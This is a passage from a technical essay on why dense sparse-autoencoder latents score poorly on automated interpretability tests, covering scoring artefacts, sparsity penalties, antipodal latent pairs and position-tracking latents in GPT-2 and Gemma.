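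EleutherAI's tools avoid this by using windows in which the latent is actually silent. The first version of detection, released in 2024, used 50 activating windows and 20 random non-activating ones per latent. In the current Delphi library, the optional search for harder examples also looks only among non-activating windows. The library's documentation does not cover the case where a latent has fewer silent windows than the test needs. If the library skipped such latents, the densest ones would be missing from any average without notice. If it used the few windows available, the score would be very noisy. With three silent windows, one mistake on them lowers the score by 0.17, compared with 0.005 when there are 100.

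The intruder test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* also takes its intruders from windows checked to contain no firing, so it could run out of intruders for a very dense latent with scattered firing.

Descriptions of other pipelines are less clear. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their ten negative windows once as text where the latent does not activate and elsewhere as random text from the collection. The difference could matter even for ordinary latents. Their SAE for Pythia-160M has about 16,000 latents, of which 160 are active on each token, so the mean density is about 1%. At that density, 28% of unchecked random windows would contain at least one activation if the latent fired independently on each token. Most latents fire less often than the mean, so the effect would typically be smaller.

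*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of eight tests for SAEs, one of which resembles detection. In that test, GPT-4o mini reads a description of a latent, along with 14 excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the latent. Two excerpts contain the latent's highest activations, two are sampled with a bias towards stronger activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of the 14 excerpts that GPT-4o mini classifies correctly.

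Papers describe the ten random excerpts differently. Karvonen and colleagues call them control sequences and don't mention checking whether the latent fires on them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls them non-activating. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) counts any of the 14 excerpts as activating if the latent exceeds 1% of its highest activation anywhere in that excerpt. This last account is probably the most reliable because it is the most detailed, even giving the excerpt length of 21 tokens.

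Even if every excerpt is labelled correctly, the mix of labels changes with density, and the score doesn't correct for this. A very rare latent almost never fires in the ten random excerpts, so a scorer that always answers no gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. If a latent fires independently with a density of 0.2, more than 99% of random excerpts are activating, and a scorer that always answers yes gets 0.99. A narrow description that leads the scorer to accept only the four chosen excerpts scores 1.0 for the rare latent and 0.29 for the dense one. The score of such a dense latent depends mostly on whether its description conveys that it fires in almost every excerpt.

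A lack of text on which the latent doesn't fire could also lower the rank correlation that Google DeepMind used to compare frequent and rare latents. If every test sequence activates the latent, a description that covers only where it fires gives the same estimate for every sequence, so the estimates can't rank them. This may explain part of the fall in DeepMind's scores at the highest frequencies, though how much depends on the length of the sequences.

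### Descriptions that are slightly too broad

Even when the silent windows are genuine and plentiful, detection penalizes some errors much more heavily when the latent is dense. Suppose a description covers every token on which the latent fires and an equal number on which it doesn't. For a latent with a density of 0.0004, about average for a wide SAE, the extra tokens appear in only 1.3% of silent windows, so the scorer rarely makes a mistake and the detection score is 0.99.

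For a latent with a density of 0.1, the extra tokens make up another tenth of the text, or 11% of the tokens where the latent is silent. The probability that a silent window contains none of them is 0.889³², or 2.3%. The scorer therefore wrongly accepts nearly all the silent windows, and the detection score falls to 0.51. In both cases, half of the tokens the description covers are wrong.

The next table compares several descriptions, assuming independent firing and a scorer that applies each description perfectly.

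| Description | Detection score, density 0.0004 | Detection score, density 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covers 10% too many tokens | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Covers twice as many tokens as it should | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Covers half the right tokens and no others | 0.75 | 0.92 |

A narrow description misses a smaller share of windows when the latent is dense. A rare latent usually fires only once in a window, so a description that misses half of its firings misses about half of those windows. A dense latent fires several times in most windows, and the scorer needs to recognise only one of those firings to answer correctly.

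When a latent's firing is scattered, this problem may matter more in practice than the shortage of silent windows, because it is already severe at a density of 0.1. Few one-sentence descriptions are accurate to within 10% of the tokens they cover. For instance, "prepositions" would be too broad for a latent that fires on most prepositions but not on "of".

Fuzzing penalises broad descriptions less. Its wrong examples have several random tokens marked, and even a description that covers twice as many tokens as it should is unlikely to fit all of them. Correct examples are harder, because the scorer should accept one only if every marked token fits. Suppose it recognises each correct mark with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It then accepts 95% of correct examples with one mark, 74% with six (about the average at a density of 0.2) and 60% with ten (about the average at 0.3).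 If it rejects every wrong example, the fuzzing scores are 0.98, 0.87 and 0.80. The real loss is probably smaller, because a scorer that accepts one preposition is likely to accept the next.

EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing created incorrect examples by marking silent tokens in activating windows, so it needed no silent windows. It marked as many silent tokens in the incorrect examples as firing tokens in the correct ones. If a latent fires on more than half of all tokens, a typical window has too few silent tokens to match that number.

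### When the window leaves out the cause

Latents that fire in long runs leave plenty of windows where they are silent, but they have a worse problem, which is that the reason a latent is on may lie outside the 32 tokens given to the scorer.

A hypothetical latent fires at constant strength on every token in the last quarter of each document and nowhere else, so its density is 0.25. For simplicity, every document has 256 tokens, the length of the sequences that Paulo and colleagues fed to the model. Each document divides into eight windows of 32 tokens, and the latent is silent in the first six and fires on every token of the last two. Across 10 million tokens, that gives about 78,000 activating windows and 234,000 silent ones, far more than the test needs.

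Now give the scorer the true description, "tokens in the last quarter of a document", and a shuffled set of windows. Nothing in the test tells it where in the document a window comes from. If late and early passages read alike, it says yes to the same share y of both kinds of window, and its detection score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(y + (1-y)\big) = 0.5$$

for any y. The perfect description scores the same as a random one.

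Some passages from late in a text contain a clue to their position, such as a sign-off or a phrase like "in conclusion". If a share c of the activating windows contains such a clue and no silent window does, the scorer does best by answering yes only when the clue appears. The score is then 0.5 + c/2, so clues in a fifth of the activating windows would raise it to 0.60. The same formula applies to a latent that stays on while a text discusses a particular person. If half of the activating windows refer to that person only as "she", and the scorer recognises the person in the other half, the true description scores 0.75.

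Fuzzing does no better on the position example. The pipeline marks every token in an activating window and, to match that proportion, every token in the silent windows too, so the marks contain no information.

Simulation also fails on separate 32-token windows, but it works for the same latent and description if the scorer can read the whole document. Even if the scorer starts predicting activity 20 tokens too late, the correlation is still 0.79 as long as it gets everything else right.

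The example is made up, but Sun and colleagues identify real dense latents that track position, and EleutherAI's 2024 release included a separate filter for positional latents. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to capture latents active over longer contexts poorly. Longer windows would mean showing the explainer fewer examples or using a much more powerful one, so they left long-range latents for future work. They add that cheap scoring makes bad descriptions easy to filter out, but for a latent like the one above, that filter would remove a correct description.

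Paulo and colleagues found that window length hardly affects average scores, but their test set of a little over 500 latents probably contained no dense ones, so the finding may not hold for dense latents.

The length of the stored sequences sets another limit. In the wide SAEs, 15% of latents never fired when the model read 256 tokens at a time, compared with 5% when it read 1,024, the length used in training. Some latents therefore seem to depend on text or positions that a 256-token sequence can't contain. Longer scoring windows wouldn't help with these latents unless the model also read longer sequences.

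### Forty windows out of 300,000

The effects described so far would lower the score of even a perfect description. A dense latent is also less likely to get a perfect description, because the explainer sees a smaller share of its firings. A latent with a density of 0.2 fires about 2 million times in 10 million tokens, and the 40 windows shown to the explainer contain about 256 of those firings, or 0.013%. A latent of average density fires nearly 4,000 times in the same number of tokens, so 40 windows contain at least 1% of its firings.

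A random sample of 40 windows is about as informative about 300,000 activating windows as about 3,000, even though it covers a much smaller fraction of them. If a pattern accounts for a share h of the activating windows, the sample misses it completely with probability (1−h)⁴⁰, which is 1.5% when the share is a tenth, 13% when it is a twentieth and 45% when it is a fiftieth. The explainer will therefore usually see at least one example of anything that the latent does often.

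If the explainer sees only the strongest examples, it matters a lot what fraction of the latent's activating windows they make up. For a rare latent with 200 activating windows, the top 40 are the strongest fifth. For a latent of average density, they are roughly the strongest hundredth. For the dense latent, they are the strongest 0.013%, and whatever they have in common may be absent from nearly all its other firings. Van der Ben and colleagues used the ten strongest examples for each description, or ten drawn at random from the strongest 100 when they tested the effect of random draws. Even within the strongest 100, which ten were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M.

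In tests by Paulo and colleagues, descriptions based on equal numbers of examples from each part of the activation range had a median fuzzing score of 0.77 and a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for descriptions based only on the strongest examples. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting windows where the latent didn't fire, but they missed more of the windows where it did, especially when it fired weakly. The latent for "buffer" and "Buffy" shows this problem, since its strongest examples were all about buffers.

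Sampling from the whole range can also fail. For the food latent, it produced a description about prepositions and possession. Prepositions and articles appear in almost any 40 windows of English, so an explainer that misses the real pattern can always describe grammar instead. A vague grammatical description of a dense latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent tracks grammar.

Both methods are likely to work less well on dense latents. The strongest examples are less representative, and examples from the whole range may be too varied to summarise except in broad terms. When a latent is dense, an overly broad explanation is the error that lowers detection scores most. Counterexamples would help, but a dense latent with scattered firing may have few windows in which it doesn't fire.

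The prompt also makes dense latents harder to explain by asking for one concise description and ruling out a list of alternatives. Suppose a dense latent responds to five unrelated patterns, each accounting for a fifth of its activating windows. Forty random windows contain about eight examples of each pattern, which is enough to identify all five. A list of all five would score 1.0, but the prompt doesn't allow one. If the explainer describes one pattern accurately, the scorer identifies a fifth of the activating windows and the detection score is 0.60. If the explainer tries to describe what all 40 windows share, it may find only that they are in English.

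EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline could be set to mark only tokens above a chosen fraction of the highest activation in each example. EleutherAI said this helps the explainer with some "densely activating features", since the marks then fall on the strongest firings instead of on half the text. But unless the test uses the same cut-off, it also counts weak firings that the description doesn't cover.

### Firing strength in simulation

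Simulation asks for the strength of each firing as well as its location, and strength matters more when firing is common. Most descriptions only cover where a latent fires. At best, such a description amounts to a perfect yes-or-no rule. With m for the latent's mean non-zero activation and s for the standard deviation, the share of variance that this rule captures is

$$r^2 = \frac{(1-p)\,m^2}{s^2+(1-p)\,m^2}$$

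The highest possible simulation score for a description without information about strength is the square root, r:

| Density | s is half of m | s equals m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The ceiling changes little until a latent is on most of the time. As density rises from 0.001 to 0.2, the ceiling drops by 0.02 in one column and 0.04 in the other. The median simulation score that Paulo and colleagues report, 0.29, is below every figure in the table, so something other than this ceiling limits the score for most latents. Firing strength alone can't explain a near-zero simulation score for a dense latent, unless the latent is on almost all the time or its strength varies by much more than its mean.

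Simulation also handles broad descriptions much more evenly than detection does. Take again a description that covers every correct token and an equal number of wrong ones. Ignoring strength for the moment, the correlation between where the description predicts firing and where the latent fires is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}}$$

Before strength is included, the simulation score is 0.71 for a very rare latent, 0.67 at a density of 0.1 and 0.61 at 0.2. Including strength multiplies the score by the ceiling in the table, provided that strength is unrelated to which tokens the description covers. If s is half of m, the score becomes 0.63 for the rare latent and 0.59 at a density of 0.1. The detection scores for the same description were 0.99 and 0.51, respectively.

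The two tests can therefore disagree sharply about which of two latents has the better description. Even on ordinary latents, they agree only moderately. Across 800 descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.44 between simulation and detection, and 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing. They attribute the closer match with fuzzing to sparsity, because when a latent rarely fires, simulating it is mostly a matter of finding the right tokens. That reasoning still holds reasonably well for a latent that fires on 20% of the text, but not for one that fires on 90%.

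### Bad descriptions and bad tests

A low score can mean that the explainer wrote a bad description or that a good description scored poorly on the test. The score that a true description would get distinguishes the two cases. If the explainer was given only the strongest firings and described them too narrowly, the low score is accurate for the description but not for the latent. A true description would score well, so better examples or a better explainer should raise the score. If windows are mislabelled or the cause is hidden, even a true description can score 0.5, and improving the explainer will not help.

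The position latent has both problems. The explainer gets 40 windows with every token marked and nothing to indicate that they come from the ends of documents, so it is unlikely to write the right description. Even if it did, the scorer couldn't use it. Someone who fixed only the explainer or only the scorer would see no improvement and might conclude that the latent had no meaning.

Scoring an artificial latent whose rule is known can show how much the test itself contributes to a low score. The artificial latent could be a short program that activates on every preposition, or throughout the last quarter of every document, with about the same density and run length as the real latent. The scorer would receive the true rule as its description. If that rule scores 0.95 and the real latent's description scores 0.5, either the description is poor or the real latent has no simple meaning. If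 the true rule also scores 0.5, the real latent's score is not evidence for or against its description.

Comparing the standard scores takes less work but gives a rougher indication. A detection score near chance alongside a simulation score of about 0.6 suggests that the description names roughly the right tokens but is too broad. When detection, fuzzing and simulation are all at chance, the latent may have no describable meaning, or its meaning may depend on text outside the window. More scoring with 32-token windows can't distinguish these two cases.

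## Whether dense latents come from the model or from training

Calling a dense latent real can mean three things. The model's activations may vary strongly along the latent's direction on many tokens, which means the dense direction exists in the model. That variation may track something a person could describe. And the model may use it, so that changing it would change the output. The first can be true without the other two. But if a dense latent is only a by-product of training the SAE, there is nothing in the model to describe, and its low explanation score is correct.

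In an early forum experiment, *Remove high-frequency features from 0_8192 layer 3*, the experimenter took a dictionary of 8,192 latents and deleted the 2,041 that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens, which brought its L0 below 40. Compared with a larger dictionary with the same L0, the pruned one rebuilt the activations less accurately but preserved the model's predictions slightly better. The experimenter took this as a sign that frequent latents mostly rebuild parts of the activations that matter little to the model's computation. Most of the deleted latents probably had densities well below 0.1, so the result may not apply to dense ones.

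### What the sparsity penalty leaves free

In a JumpReLU SAE, the penalty on each token is a fixed amount λ for every active latent. The average penalty over a batch of tokens is therefore

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = \lambda M \bar{p}$$

where p̄ is the mean density of the M latents. Smith and colleagues point out that this fixes the mean of the densities and ignores their spread. One latent with a density of 0.2 costs exactly as much as 500 latents with a density of 0.0004. The same is true of TopK SAEs, where k sets the sum of the densities and nothing else.

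Training will produce a dense latent when firing that latent lowers the loss on many tokens. Suppose the other latents leave an error on some token, and let c be the projection of this error onto the latent's unit-length decoder vector. If the latent fires with activation c, the squared error falls by c² and the penalty rises by λ, so firing lowers the loss whenever c is greater than √λ. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) derive the JumpReLU threshold from the same trade-off in *AbsTopK*.

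Suppose c follows a bell curve around zero. If the threshold is half a standard deviation, the latent fires on 31% of tokens, and a second latent with the opposite decoder vector can cover another 31% at the other end of the curve. With a threshold of one standard deviation, each latent fires on 16% of tokens, and with a threshold of two, each fires on 2.3%. A direction therefore gets dense latents when activations vary enough along it relative to the threshold, whatever causes the variation.

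The type of SAE also matters, since Gated SAEs lack the cluster of very frequent latents seen in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that penalising the size of activations, as Gated SAEs do, would remove the frequent latents from JumpReLU SAEs too, but had not checked.

Training can hide dense features as well. Suppose the model represents "this is a noun" on every noun, and the SAE has one latent for nouns in general and another for the word "detector". On that word, the SAE can activate one latent instead of two by building the noun direction into the "detector" latent and leaving the general latent inactive. This is called feature absorption, and it can make a latent's density much lower than the share of tokens on which the model represents the concept. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* warns that absorption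 breaks up the latents for general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech. It recommends Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the activations both with the full dictionary and with only a small first group of latents.

### Penalising frequent latents

The extra penalty that Smith and colleagues tested is a term that grows with the square of a latent's density. With it, the full penalty can be written as

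$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

where p₀ is the density at which the two terms are equal. With p₀ at 0.1, a latent with a density of 0.0004 costs only 0.4% more than before, while one at 0.1 costs twice as much and one at 0.3 four times as much. They kept the linear term because a purely squared penalty is too lenient on very rare latents. With the mean density held fixed, it would push all the densities towards that mean, and the SAE would lose its rare latents along with its frequent ones.

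The penalty suppressed the frequent latents without noticeably changing the rest of the distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than in standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Frequency-weighted explanation scores tended to be better than those of standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0.

Smith and colleagues are unsure whether this is an improvement, because the penalty may simply split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". They suspect that Gated SAEs may do the same. The penalty's formula strongly favors such a split. With p₀ at 0.1, a latent with a density of 0.3 contributes 1.2λ to the penalty, while ten latents that each fire on a different tenth of the same tokens contribute 0.39λ in total. The split therefore reduces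 the penalty by about two thirds even if the reconstruction stays the same, whereas under the standard penalty both versions contribute 0.3λ.

A reader objected in the comments that frequent latents might be the axes of a real dense subspace, which would make them fire often and look uninterpretable at first glance. Splitting them would then move the SAE further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores improved. One of the researchers replied that something like this was "pretty plausible" and that the team was sharing an idea, not recommending a better method. The objection applies to any attempt to judge the penalty by explanation scores, because the standard tests favour rare latents for reasons unrelated to meaning. Splitting a dense latent could therefore raise its scores without making anything clearer.

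Google DeepMind nevertheless used a penalty of this kind in Gemma Scope 2, its collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the main penalty pulls the number of active latents on each token towards a target but doesn't control how density varies across latents, so the team added a second penalty on frequent latents. An aggressive version of this second penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training also included a Matryoshka loss. This loss encouraged general latents, while the frequency penalty limited how often they could fire.

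McDougall and colleagues also plotted interpretability against firing frequency for SAEs on the second-smallest model, Gemma 3 1B. In their test, which resembles detection, latents that fired more often were slightly less interpretable. This plot is closer to a breakdown of detection scores by density than anything in the studies described earlier, but it provides little evidence about dense latents because the training was designed to prevent them.

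Removing dense latents from an SAE does not change the model's activations, which still vary as strongly along the same directions. The SAE must either represent that variation with latents that fire less often or leave it as error. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, reconstruction error rose only slightly, which suggests that the rarer latents represented most of that variation. Whether an SAE has dense latents therefore depends partly on how it is trained, and evidence for dense directions in the model has to come from the activations themselves.

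### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the dense subspace from the activations and training a new SAE on what remained. They began with a TopK SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text, and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, then removing it replaces each activation vector x with

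$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

The new SAE developed hardly any dense latents in the remaining dimensions, whereas it should have developed a fresh set if training tended to produce them from any data. As a control, Sun and colleagues trained a third SAE after removing the subspace of an equally large set of non-dense latents. It had many more dense latents than the SAE trained without the dense subspace. They found the same pattern with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

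In every SAE from this experiment, the number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps and then stayed stable. This rules out the idea that dense latents are noise from late in training, or that longer training would remove them. But a bias in the training process that was present from the first step could produce the same pattern, so the retraining experiment is more informative.

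The experiment gives good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the activations, but its control matches the number of latents and not the amount of variance removed. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens contributes to the reconstruction 500 times as often as one that fires on 0.04%, so the dense subspace almost certainly contains far more of the variance than the control subspace. Removing the dense subspace eliminates the directions along which activations most often cross the threshold for firing. By the calculation above, dense latents should then disappear even if the variation along those directions had no describable cause.

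Sun and colleagues conclude that their results challenge efforts to remove dense latents with extra penalties. One of the coauthors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, helped develop DeepMind's penalty. The conclusion is compatible with that work because the penalty can suppress dense latents while the dense directions remain in the model.

### Antipodal pairs

Dense latents also have an unusual geometry. Sun and colleagues found that many of them form antipodal pairs, whose vectors point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, they gave each latent an antipodality score:

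$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left[ \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j\right) \cdot \cos\!\left(d_i, d_j\right) \right]$$

Here e and d are the encoder and decoder vectors, and the cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A latent with an exact opposite scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. A score of 0.9 could come from two cosines of about −0.95, which would put both pairs of vectors about 18 degrees from exactly opposite. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked the cosines separately and found that the highest scores came only from opposite vectors.

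The score rose strongly with density. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The trend also held for TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and for a JumpReLU SAE on layer 16. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token.

Antipodal pairs of dense latents follow from the rule that latent activations can't be negative. Suppose a model represents a quantity by moving its activations one way along a line for high values and the other way for low values. A single latent can only add a positive multiple of its decoder vector, so it covers half the line. Zhu and colleagues show that a standard SAE therefore needs two opposite latents for one axis, using male and female as their example. An antipodal pair is best understood as representing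 one quantity, with one latent for the positive side and one for the negative.

This makes it less likely that dense latents are a random collection of leftover directions, since two separate units have to line up almost exactly. But any direction with enough variation on both sides of the average would produce a pair. The pairing shows that activations often vary in both directions along a line, but not what causes them to vary.

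In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest latents of a different kind of network, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. It reads a model's activations at one layer and predicts the output of the MLPs (the parts of a transformer layer that process each token separately) at that layer and later ones. Chen and Batson compared the latents' decoder vectors and found no antipodal pairs. Three latents, for content words, newlines and commas, had cosines of about 0.5 with each other. The two with the most opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine of only −0.14.

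Anthropic sees no contradiction, because SAEs and transcoders solve different problems. An SAE has to represent both directions along a line to reproduce the activation vector. A transcoder latent represents a step in a computation, and a computation triggered in one direction need not have a counterpart with the opposite effect in the other. The pairs therefore result from reconstructing activations with positive numbers. Dense latents do not depend on that, since a transcoder also has them. Chen and Batson were surprised to find dense latents in such a large dictionary, where they expected them to split into rarer ones.

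### SAEs with signed latents or a separate dense part

If an antipodal pair of latents represents one quantity, an SAE that allows negative activations should need only one latent for it. Zhu and colleagues built such an SAE, AbsTopK, which keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. One of its latents is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". On four language models, AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most sparsity levels.

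Later results are mixed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that switching from TopK to AbsTopK reduced error by around 30–40% on synthetic data but increased it on activations from real language and vision models, perhaps because of differences in training. AbsTopK still produced the most stable dictionaries in both real models. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found, in a very small test, that a Gated SAE with 128 signed latents had the same error (0.00996) and almost the same L0 (about 9.2) as an ordinary Gated SAE with 256 latents, as expected if each signed latent can replace a pair.

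Signed latents would not make scoring easier. If two latents with a density of 0.3 never fire together, merging them creates one latent with a density of 0.6. A detection test would then have fewer silent windows. Predicting whether the latent fires would also not distinguish positive activations from negative ones, so the scorer would have to predict the sign as well.

Another option is to let a separate component handle the dense part. Some of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 have what McDougall and colleagues call an affine skip connection, which adds a linear function of the input to the output:

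$$\hat{y}(x) = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The skip term is active on every token, so the transcoder can represent the linear part of the layer's behaviour without using latents. Adding the skip term improved reconstruction at a given L0 in both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

The same method can't be used directly in an SAE because an SAE's target is its own input. W_skip could become the identity matrix and reproduce x perfectly, leaving nothing for the latents to reconstruct. A dense part in an SAE would have to be limited to a few directions. Sun and colleagues suggest that future work explore designs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces.

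### A stable subspace with unstable axes

An SAE starts training from random weights, so a property of the model should reappear in SAEs trained from different random seeds. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense subspace reappears but the individual dense latents do not, because different runs divide the subspace along different axes.

The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Suppose two rare features occur on different tokens and point in perpendicular directions. If each feature has its own latent, only one latent fires per occurrence. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, each is an equal mixture of the two features, and reconstructing either feature takes both latents. This doubles the number of firings, so the penalty strongly favours the correct axes. Now suppose both features are present on every token and follow independent normal distributions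 with equal variance. The variation is then the same in every direction within the plane they span, so every pair of perpendicular axes gives the same reconstruction error and the same number of firings. The axes the SAE learns therefore depend on the seed.

Real features won't be this symmetrical, but the example shows how a describable subspace can yield latents that are hard to describe. If a latent is an equal mixture of two independent features with equal variance, activations predicted from a perfect description of one feature have a correlation of only 0.71 with the latent. With five features, the correlation falls to 0.45. An explainer that correctly identified one feature would still get a poor simulation score. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the model's true dense features without lining up with them. Anthropic suggests that some of its uninterpretable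 dense latents may be part of a more interpretable subspace.

The score of a single dense latent may therefore partly reflect the seed. A better test would be to look for describable directions anywhere in the dense subspace and check whether they recur across seeds.

SAEs trained on different layers show a similar consistency. Sun and colleagues measured the median angle between the subspaces spanned by latents with densities above 0.2 at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The subspaces overlapped closely among layers 0 to 4 and again among layers 10 to 22, then changed in the last few layers. Subspaces spanned by 100 random non-dense latents were nearly perpendicular from one layer to the next. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since separate training runs produced related dense subspaces. But some overlap is expected because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a direction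 with high variance at one layer will often have high variance at the next.

### Variance without a describable cause

High variance could explain most of these findings even if none of the dense directions had a meaning. One way to examine this is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. If dense latents only reconstructed the largest sources of variance, they should lie close to the first few components.

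A workshop abstract, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reports that dense latents align with principal directions of variance. The fuller study by Sun and colleagues found this to be only partly true. One antipodal pair consistently reconstructed most of the first principal component, with a cosine above 0.75, but the other dense latents did not lie mainly within even the first five components. The pair aligned with the first component was generally not interpretable at first sight and did not fit any of the study's categories, which group dense latents by what they track or do.

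These results rule out the simplest version of the variance explanation, in which dense latents are just copies of the top components. A weaker version is still possible, because the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and a direction can vary enough to cross the firing threshold often without being among the top five. A more informative test would be to compare the variance along each dense direction with how often its latents fire, and to see whether the dense subspace is anything more than the 50 or 100 directions with the highest variance.

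Suppose researchers added random noise to every activation vector along one arbitrary direction, drawing a new value for each token from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the firing threshold. An SAE trained on these activations could lower its loss by learning two opposite latents for that direction, each with a density of about 16%. These latents would probably appear early in training and return with every seed. Removing the direction would stop them from forming, while removing a few rare latents would not. The pair would therefore pass the retraining, training-time and antipodality tests, although no explanation could predict when either latent fires. It would fail the tests that Sun and colleagues used to link dense latents to token position or word type, because those tests measure what a latent tracks. Researchers could run this experiment as a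 control to check which tests the noise latents pass and what explanation scores they get.

A trained transformer adds no random numbers when it processes a text, so its activations depend on the text, but a sum of many small, unrelated effects could still look random. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are mixtures of sparse features like this. An SAE that misses many rare features leaves their contributions in the reconstruction error, and a dense latent could reduce that error by tracking their sum.

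There is some evidence that SAEs can miss most of the features in their data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, the most frequent ones. This result also gives some reason to think that dense latents come from the model, because it suggests that SAEs are best at finding features that occur often.

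Larger dictionaries should reduce these leftovers because they have room for more of the rare features. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues varied both the dictionary size and L0, and the latents aligned with the first principal component persisted without becoming much more numerous. Dense latents were also present in Anthropic's transcoder with 30 million latents. Leftovers from rare features may therefore account for some dense latents, but are unlikely to account for all of them.

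## Dense latents that track position and word type

Some dense latents track properties of a text that can be computed without a language model, such as a token's position or whether it is part of a noun. These latents are the best candidates for having a plain meaning, because anyone can check their descriptions directly against the text.

### Position in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found early examples in 2024, when they inspected the densest latents of various TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 64-token texts. The two densest latents were the same in every SAE. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more the closer a token was to the end of the text. The other was active on about 35% and fired more the closer a token was to the beginning, except on the first token. Gao and colleagues thought both would have fired even more often if TopK had not cut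 off their weaker activations.

The third densest latent, active on about 30% of tokens, responded to the first token. Its activation there was typically between 14.6 and 14.8, while its activations on other tokens were much smaller and followed no visible pattern. The first token makes up only 1.6% of a 64-token text, so about 95% of this latent's activations were the small, unexplained ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that these are interference from other activation vectors that happen to point slightly along the first-token direction. Another recurring latent, active on about 20% of tokens, fired most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates, chapter numbers and chess notation, but a random sample of its activations usually looked unrelated to repetition.

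A description that fits only a latent's strong activations can score well on one test and badly on another. Suppose the first-token latent's small activations all equal 1. The description "first token of the text" then gets a simulation score of 0.97, because the few large values account for most of the variance. Detection counts a window as activating however weakly the latent fires, so the same description misses every activating window that doesn't begin a text.

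Gao and colleagues often found opposing latents among the ten densest, and the first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have an opposite. The rarer latent in each pair never looked interpretable. They conjectured that this was a failure of optimisation, with the rarer latent cancelling out spurious activations in the denser one. But the rarer latent would also be hard to interpret if the two together represented a single quantity, as in the antipodal pairs described earlier. It would fire where the quantity is low, and tokens that lack a property often have nothing else in common.

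The same few latents recur across training runs, yet *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that individual dense latents change with the random seed. These findings seem to conflict. Activations may vary much more along the position directions than along other dense directions, so that training produces nearly the same axes every time. Or the axes may differ slightly between runs, which Gao and colleagues could have missed because they matched the latents by inspection.

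Simulation could have detected the late-position latent if the scorer had read the whole text. Suppose the latent is inactive for the first 38 tokens and then rises steadily to the 64th. A scorer told only that the latent gets stronger towards the end might predict a steady rise from the first token to the last, which would still score 0.84.

Neuron to Graph (N2G), another method that Gao and colleagues used, could in principle detect, without a language model, that a latent tracks position. It takes a text that activates the latent and finds the shortest ending that still activates it. It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding to see which ones matter. For a late-position latent, this should produce a long row of wildcards, meaning "any token with at least this many before it". N2G also inserts a padding token at the beginning to check whether absolute position matters, which should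 reveal a first-token latent.

Researchers had other reasons to expect position latents in GPT-2. Before the first layer, the model adds a learned vector for each position to the vector for each token, so every activation includes position from the start. Chughtai and Lau's *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (2024) examines the positional latents of an SAE trained on this sum. Earlier in 2024, Gurnee and colleagues had described "position neurons" in GPT-2 models. Gemma 2 adds no such vectors and handles position inside its attention layers, so any direction for position in its residual stream must be computed by the model.

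### A test for position in Gemma 2 2B

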